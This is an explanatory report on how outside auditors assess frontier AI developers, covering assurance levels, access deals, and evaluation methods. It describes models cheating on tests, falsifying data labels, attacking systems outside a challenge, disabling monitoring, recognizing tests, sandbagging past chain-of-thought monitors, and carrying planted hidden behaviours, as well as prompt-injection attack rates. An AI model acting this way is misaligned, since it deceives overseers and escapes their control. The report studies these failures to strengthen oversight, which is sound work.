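Even a perfect test of a model can mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". An auditor might examine the flagship product while engineers use an internal version with wider permissions. The developer might loosen a filter the week after the audit, or connect two components that are each safe alone but dangerous together. It might also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers set in training, exposed to thieves. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

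Auditors therefore ask for evidence about the organization as well. Each kind has its own blind spot, as these illustrative cases show.

| Evidence | A violation it can expose | A violation it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The developer ran a safety test five times and reported only the best result | Work on machines that keep no logs |
| Training data | The developer trained the model on the questions of a test it then reported passing | A later round of training on data the auditor never received |
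| Compute records | A large training run that appears in no safety document | A small but dangerous round of retraining that looks like routine work |
| Decision records | An executive approved a release before a required test had finished | An approval given by word of mouth |
| Staff interviews | Engineers routinely skip a check that the written policy requires | Misconduct known only to people whom the auditor did not meet |

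An auditor can check for hidden training runs by subtracting the computation explained in a developer's records from the total its chips could have performed. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10^27 in total over a year. If the records explain 92% of that total, the other 8% is about 10^26 operations, enough to train a hidden model at the threshold in the American state laws. This accounting is difficult to do properly, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take a developer's compute figures on trust.

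A recent assessment of Anthropic shows what internal records can add. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with the private version and concluded that the public one understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up. The evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), so nobody could have reached the same conclusion by testing the public products. An auditor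 looking for the false or misleading statements that California's SB 53 forbids would also have to compare the public and private versions, although an understatement does not necessarily break any rule.

Generous access is less useful if auditors don't have time to use it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face hack had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

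### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tie the confidence an audit deserves to how much access and time the auditors had. Staff of the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce were among the paper's many co-authors.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as stated in January 2026 |
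|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
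| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; compute and decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; every relevant employee, system and decision; extensive continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
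| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

The two lower levels largely assume that the developer is honest. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's formal statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence, but still assumes that the parts examined resemble the rest and that nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. Suppose a company made 3 of its 200 release decisions without a required test. An auditor who draws 20 of the records at random has a 73% chance of seeing none of the three. If the company chooses the 20 records, it can leave out all three.

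Such audits can still be useful, because a company may break its rules through haste or confusion without trying to hide anything. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies with revenues in the billions, so money is probably not the main obstacle to AAL-2. AAL-4 is meant for cases where even a hostile party must be able to rely on the result, such as a treaty between rival states.

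Access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator of one model receives, whereas assurance levels (AALs) describe how far to trust a conclusion that may concern the whole company. A team with white-box access to a single model could have AL3 and still support no more than an AAL-1 conclusion about the company if it never saw a decision record or spoke to anyone there. Definitions of "black-box" access also differ. Brundage and colleagues include the raw scores behind a model's choice of words in the black-box access of AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues class the closely related probabilities as grey-box. Auditors who list the files and models they examined and the people they spoke to will give readers a better idea of the evidence than those who only name a level.

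### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access, even for honest auditors. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities. A model that doesn't refuse requests would be useful to anyone planning a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies fear losing proprietary information to rivals in this way.

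The simplest precaution is to let auditors read material without taking it away. In a pilot between July 21 and August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. But a developer that supplies the computer may be able to see what the auditor opens. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that keep the developer from observing the tests, so that it cannot prepare its next model for the same questions.

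Confidentiality agreements cover what auditors remember, and they can be very broad. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, the company's confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work that the evaluator produces by using them. Under those terms, an evaluator's discovery of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model would be OpenAI's confidential information. Companies planning a merger have a narrower tool, the "clean team", whose members see a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An audit firm can also divide the material among several people, which limits what any one of them could leak but makes contradictions between documents harder to notice.

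Secure computing may eventually reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer system that should keep its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. The developer puts in a model, the evaluator puts in a test, and only the agreed result comes out, so neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials involved only small systems that no customer used. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone has to be online at the same time and that the tools must become more efficient to handle large computations reliably. For now, a more practical option is an interface that runs certain grey-box and white-box analyses for the evaluator without handing over the weights.

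The public then reads a redacted report. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, as METR acknowledged in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. That is a serious argument, but outsiders cannot judge how well it fits the missing passages. They have to trust METR's reading of them, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

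A developer could also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as standards for financial audits allow. The company would then have a reason to find a safe way to share the material.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried out organizational access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16.

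Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the unedited chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

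Using internal models was an important change from ordinary pre-release testing. A developer's staff may give an unreleased model access to the company's own code and computers months before any customer sees it. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) argues that this approach is much more promising than studying a single model on its launch day as a way to assess misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

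METR also collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a web summary of the document, gives the total as 44. Some incidents came from public documents, some from private reports by the companies, and some from METR's own tests, in which agents had cheated. The total therefore depends on what the companies had noticed and were willing to share. It cannot show how often agents misbehave, and a company that looked harder could easily appear worse than one that did not.

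METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have kept them running if the company had made a determined effort to shut them down.

On the assurance scale, this exercise falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It resembled AAL-2 in covering internal models, past incidents and working practices across each company. But METR depended heavily on information that the companies provided. Before approving the use of its material, any company with something to hide could also have withdrawn without readers learning that it had taken part. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

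### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations. OpenAI says the resources on offer include source code, training data, monitoring systems, saved versions of models from different stages of training, and conversations with researchers, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor receives only what it and OpenAI agree its task requires. The details below come mainly from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, who quotes the terms at length.

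- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is to assess whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in tests or in internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The duration and the technical records fit AAL-2, but the staff access falls short of it.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can sample saved versions of the model, records of its attempts and the alerts from monitoring, and can set its own priorities within those limits. This is AAL-2 evidence about a single training run, too narrow for an AAL-2 conclusion about the company.
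- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models. That is AAL-1, although the two sides intend to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027 with broader access.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, is to help monitor and debug training runs. It may well see more of the models' internals than the others do. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so the work is closer to consultancy than to an audit, and an assurance level does not really apply.

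OpenAI places its tightest restrictions on evidence of how the company itself behaves. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI must approve employees before Apollo may speak to them. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wants to report a manager is unlikely to accept those terms, but may well be the person an auditor most needs to hear from.

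Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Intellectual property is a broad category at a company whose code, data and training methods are all valuable. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

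Standards are lacking, but METR had published a proposal the month before. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* offered methods for analysing a developer's internal incidents, the safeguards around its agents and the effect of AI on the speed of its research. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR's proposal for assessing alignment.

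According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI presents the programme as support for its pledge under the White House accord, and Apollo and METR will examine some of its controls. An auditor under the Illinois law will also have to judge compliance, which will require access to the decision records and staff that these agreements mostly leave out.

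### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in an essay on September 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe models during training, follow decisions about them, talk to staff directly, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Only the last of these tasks is missing from OpenAI's four agreements. The first partner was the consultancy Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic said that many details remained unsettled, so it is too early to give Faculty's work a level.

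Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

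Most safety auditors could do without customer names, but withholding a model's architecture would limit their work more. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR expected monitoring to work partly because the design of each company's best model prevented it from reasoning at length without a written chain of thought. If a developer changed that design, a model might be able to plan at length without leaving anything for a monitor to read. Anthropic could confirm that its model has this limitation without revealing the rest of the architecture, but METR would then have to accept the answer without checking it.

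METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest but do not work as quasi-employees. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This review is AAL-1 at most, because SecureBio is checking one part of a document that Anthropic wrote.

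METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest of these to AAL-2, and it gives METR more freedom to talk to staff than OpenAI has offered anyone. This judgement is based on the terms Anthropic has announced, and METR would still have to examine compute records, release decisions and past incidents under those terms before it could issue an AAL-2 conclusion. AAL-3 would require white-box access to every model, the authority to examine any system or decision, and enough independent evidence about computing to detect a hidden training run. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners have legal authority, whereas METR works in Anthropic's offices at the company's invitation.

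## Testing the model

Even with good access to a model, an evaluator who wants to know, for example, how well it can break into computer networks has to decide what to ask of it, how hard to push it and what to conclude from the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets out a procedure based on the company's work with outside testers, and most of it would suit any developer's models.

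### From a claim to a score

The evaluator first chooses which claim to test, because "we tested it for hacking" could mean several things. The claim might be that the model can break into a network, that the developer's safeguards would stop a criminal from using it to do so, or that it hacks better than a rival model. To find out what the model can do, the evaluator should give it the best tools available and, if possible, use a version that does not refuse. To test the safeguards, the evaluator leaves them on and attacks them as a determined criminal would. To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget, even if neither then performs at its best.

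The testers then need a set of tasks, perhaps 50 practice networks with known weaknesses. Public tasks are risky because the model may have been trained on the answers or may be able to look them up, so OpenAI recommends private or newly written ones. The testers also have to check that every task is solvable, because a missing file or a scoring rule that requires an unstated detail can make a capable model look weak.

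The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. An AI agent runs in a "harness", software that gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness preserved the important parts of its earlier work. Performance also depends on the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget on its practice networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still rising at the highest budget, so a score of this kind is a lower bound on what the model can do.

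A low success rate can also mislead, because attackers can try again. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a break-in costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. Repeated attempts can also defeat a model's safeguards. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that, on a subset of the attacks, a single try made the models break their rules 20% to 60% of the time, and ten tries succeeded nearly every time.

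Software can score most hacking tasks by checking whether the model retrieved a secret file. Somebody should still read a sample of the transcripts, because the model may have refused a task it could have done, or found the file without hacking. METR, for example, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes people if the model succeeds at it half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded the successes that came from cheating.

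The report should state how uncertain the score is. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks the evaluator picked and how the model performed on them, but not for the effects of a poor harness or an inadequate budget. Readers also need to know the harness, the budget, and how many runs the evaluator excluded and why.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended more on how it treated cheating than on anything else. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails and the unedited chain of thought, and had the right to approve what METR published. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It caught Sol cheating more often than it had caught any other public model tested with the same harness. In one task,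 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same set of runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have managed some of these tasks honestly |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several informative long tasks |
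| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure | The model gets credit for work it did not do |

A law that applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours would cover Sol under two of these treatments but not under METR's usual one. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own numbers, which the independent test was supposed to supplement.

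METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If an evaluator forbids shortcuts more clearly, the same model may appear better behaved.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

One genuine break-in is enough to prove that a model can break in. A model that fails repeatedly may still have the ability, because the failures may only be the result of a poor harness, a small budget or the model's unwillingness.

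A success on a test is stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose that, before testing, the evaluator thinks the model is as likely to have the ability as to lack it, and that the test would reveal the ability in 60% of the models that have it. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability. After a failure, the chance that the model has it is still 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 95%, the same failure would leave a chance of only about 5%. Nobody knows the detection rate for a new model, so an evaluator who writes "we found no evidence of the ability" could be in either position.

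### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Some safety claims are about how often a model does something, such as attacking a computer it has no permission to access. The calculation behind the 300 stop orders also applies to these claims. After *n* independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests.

If the model is used 10 million times, a failure rate just below 0.1%, which the tests can't rule out, would produce almost 10,000 failures. To get the bound down to 10 failures in 10 million uses, the evaluator would need about 3 million tests with no failures.

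OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's own staff, with GPT-6 Astra taking the last turn and another model flagging misbehaviour. No run received the most serious flag, which is reserved for misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. By the same formula, the rate of such flags is below about 0.0055%, which could still mean as many as 550 in 10 million tasks. Misbehaviour of this kind could be more common than the flags suggest, because the flagging model may not recognize all of it. Astra received 34 flags at the next level down, for actions such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without approval.

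The formula assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose the 3,000 tests cover only routine tasks, and 1% of real use involves an unusual situation in which the model fails a fifth of the time. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.2%, or 20,000 failures in 10 million uses, which is twice the bound. Repeating scenarios causes a similar problem. If the evaluator ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to 30 tests than to 3,000, and the bound is closer to 10%.

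In Apollo Research's tests of Astra, the bound failed when the instructions changed. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified the data labels. It never did in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, which gives an upper bound of about 0.015%. Without that explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times the bound. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. An evaluator who had run only the first version would have calculated the bound correctly but greatly underestimated how often Astra falsifies labels under ordinary instructions.

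OpenAI's headline result had the same weakness. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, reports a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. But when the UK's AI Security Institute ran Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, Astra attacked systems outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. After the Institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI later amended its system card to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

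### When a model recognizes the test

In the Institute's challenges, Astra often considered in its chain of thought that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes identified real inaccuracies in the simulation. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness". It can make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model attacks only targets it believes are fake, or less dangerous than it is, if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test. The Institute could not yet say how much the suspicion had influenced Astra.

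The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model says it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* (September 2025) reports that Anthropic's model told its evaluators it recognized the test, or refused to go along with it, about 13% of the time. Some test suites are much easier to recognize. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 identified OpenAI's older tests as tests 99.72% of the time.

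OpenAI introduced its replays of real tasks partly to solve this problem. The replays are fairly realistic: when OpenAI asked a model to pick the genuine record from a pair, the model chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Even so, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The last comparison is rough because those records came from a mixture of models. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released in November, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

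Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses any awareness it does not put into words. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of such mentions is not evidence that the model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside all six models it examined that separates test prompts from real ones, but the signal did not necessarily predict whether a model would mention being tested. Anthropic has looked for similar signals in its model Claude Mythos Preview. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of the company's findings, reports that the model voiced awareness in about 1% of its turns and showed it only in its internal activity in another 6.5%. The summary also reports that about 29% of whole transcripts showed private suspicion of a test.

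These figures don't prove that the models are faking good behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes research in which the effects vary in size and direction from model to model. OpenAI repeated its comparison of Astra and Sol using only the tasks in which neither model had voiced awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer of the serious flags, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol, but the comparison doesn't exclude tasks in which a model was aware and didn't say so.

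If a model passes every test, a cautious evaluator could discard the tests it recognized. If the model recognized 29% of 3,000 tests, 2,130 would remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.14%. If it recognized 99.72%, as GPT-5.2 did on the older tests, about eight would remain, and the bound would rise to roughly 31%. Even these corrected bounds would be too low if the model recognized some tests without the evaluator noticing. Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

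METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. It warned that much cleaner results from a later model could be more concerning, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Astra's results are cleaner, and its test awareness is higher. Better training could explain the cleaner results, but behavioural tests alone can't show whether the cause is better training or test awareness.

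Researchers disagree about how bad the situation is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Both could be right, since Mallen was describing current models and Selsam was describing a trend in testing.

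### Underperforming on purpose

"Sandbagging" means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that sandbags a test of hacking ability looks less dangerous than it is, so its developer may release it with weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic's risk report, a person could instruct a model to sandbag, or a model might do it unprompted to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

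Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, after learning from the test materials that high scores might lead its developers to remove the tested ability or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognized a test of its alignment, compared with none of the runs without a motive to sandbag. If the model knew researchers were looking for sandbagging, it had a good reason not to do it.

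OpenAI has shown that Astra can sandbag. When its researchers instructed the model to underperform without alerting the monitors that read its chain of thought, it succeeded. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this without being instructed to.

An unexpectedly low score is hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biology tests. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found both improvements and regressions. thezvi suspects that the model recognized the test and deliberately underperformed. It is also possible that the results differ because the evaluators' tests measured different skills. An auditor could investigate by adding tools, raising the budget or training the model on a few correct answers to see whether the score rises sharply.

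### Searching for planted flaws

Nobody knows how many hidden flaws a real model has, so researchers can't measure what share of them an audit would find. Instead, they plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model the objective of exploiting errors in how its training rewarded it, and trained it to conceal this objective. They then gave the model to four teams with various auditing tools, and three of the teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. This is encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 99%.

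The UK's AI Security Institute got a much less encouraging result when it tested auditors on sandbagging. In the main game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A "blue team" of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

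In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

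Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator could therefore use this method to measure how dangerous a model is, but an auditor could not rely on it to determine whether the model is deceptive. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the method may not suit messy, open-ended tasks, where a perfect demonstration is hard to write, and that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model.

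One blue team and a handful of models are too few to give a detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues ran more audits on more models by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. Their benchmark, AuditBench, consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and trained not to confess to it. One subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

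The agent found the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised that to 58%. It used a second model to write varied opening texts for the tested model to continue, and needed no access to the tested model's internals. Tools that examined the internals helped with some models and distracted the agent with others. This last result seems to contradict the Institute's game, in which examining the internals worked better than reading outputs. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and often failed to follow up good clues. A stronger agent might get more from the same access.

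Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. Nobody knows which type more closely resembles a frontier model that has developed an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training.

Even the 22.2% may overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. The agent knew that there was a behaviour to find, whereas a real auditor has to consider that there may be none, or several. The agent could also make ten guesses and succeed if any one was right. A real auditor who reported ten flaws to a developer's board, nine of them false, would soon lose the board's trust. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour through narrow training changes only a small part of a model's internals, which may make it easier to find than a flaw that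 emerged diffusely. Tests could also understate how well auditors would do. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team set out to fool the auditors, so its models may be harder to catch than ones that learned to sandbag by accident.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that does better on both planted and natural flaws. It trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour picks it up faster than one that does not. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they were based on. It also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, a flaw that nobody planted. Training 5% of the adjustable weights brought this behaviour to 64% of the level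 that full training produced. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had failed to find in the model, the figure was 0%.

The method improves on prompting because the auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour. But the auditor must already suspect the behaviour to write examples of it, and needs permission to train the model. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

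### Comparing developers on the same tests

Most public data on model safety come from developers, who choose their own tests. In early December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which tests many companies' models on the same 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

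One benchmark measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. An outsider could not have made this comparison from the four companies' own reports, because a low cheating rate on one company's test may only mean that the test offered few chances to cheat. The wide gaps also show that current models can avoid heavy cheating, so a developer whose model has a high rate can't easily excuse it by saying that everyone has the same problem.

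The ranking changes with the hazard. Another benchmark covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best results. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A single safety score for each company would hide most of these differences, and Google's would average one of the best results with one of the worst.

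In October the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released CheatBench, which also measures how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 78% for Grok and 75% for Gemini. Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Grok or Gemini on both tests, but its rate on CheatBench was nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. An auditor could reasonably cite the two tests as evidence that one model is more honest than another, but not as a forecast of how often either will cheat in a customer's office.

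Even the best score allows a good deal of cheating. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says the rate to aim for is "very close to 0%", because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at its measured rate of 0.8% and had 50 opportunities a day, it would cheat about once every two and a half days. A company running 1,000 such agents would have about 400 cases to find each day.

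## Monitoring between audits

Audit conclusions go out of date because developers keep retraining the model, rewriting the software around it, adjusting its safeguards and giving it new kinds of work. If a developer changes a model every three weeks, a yearly audit describes the current version for only about three weeks of the year.

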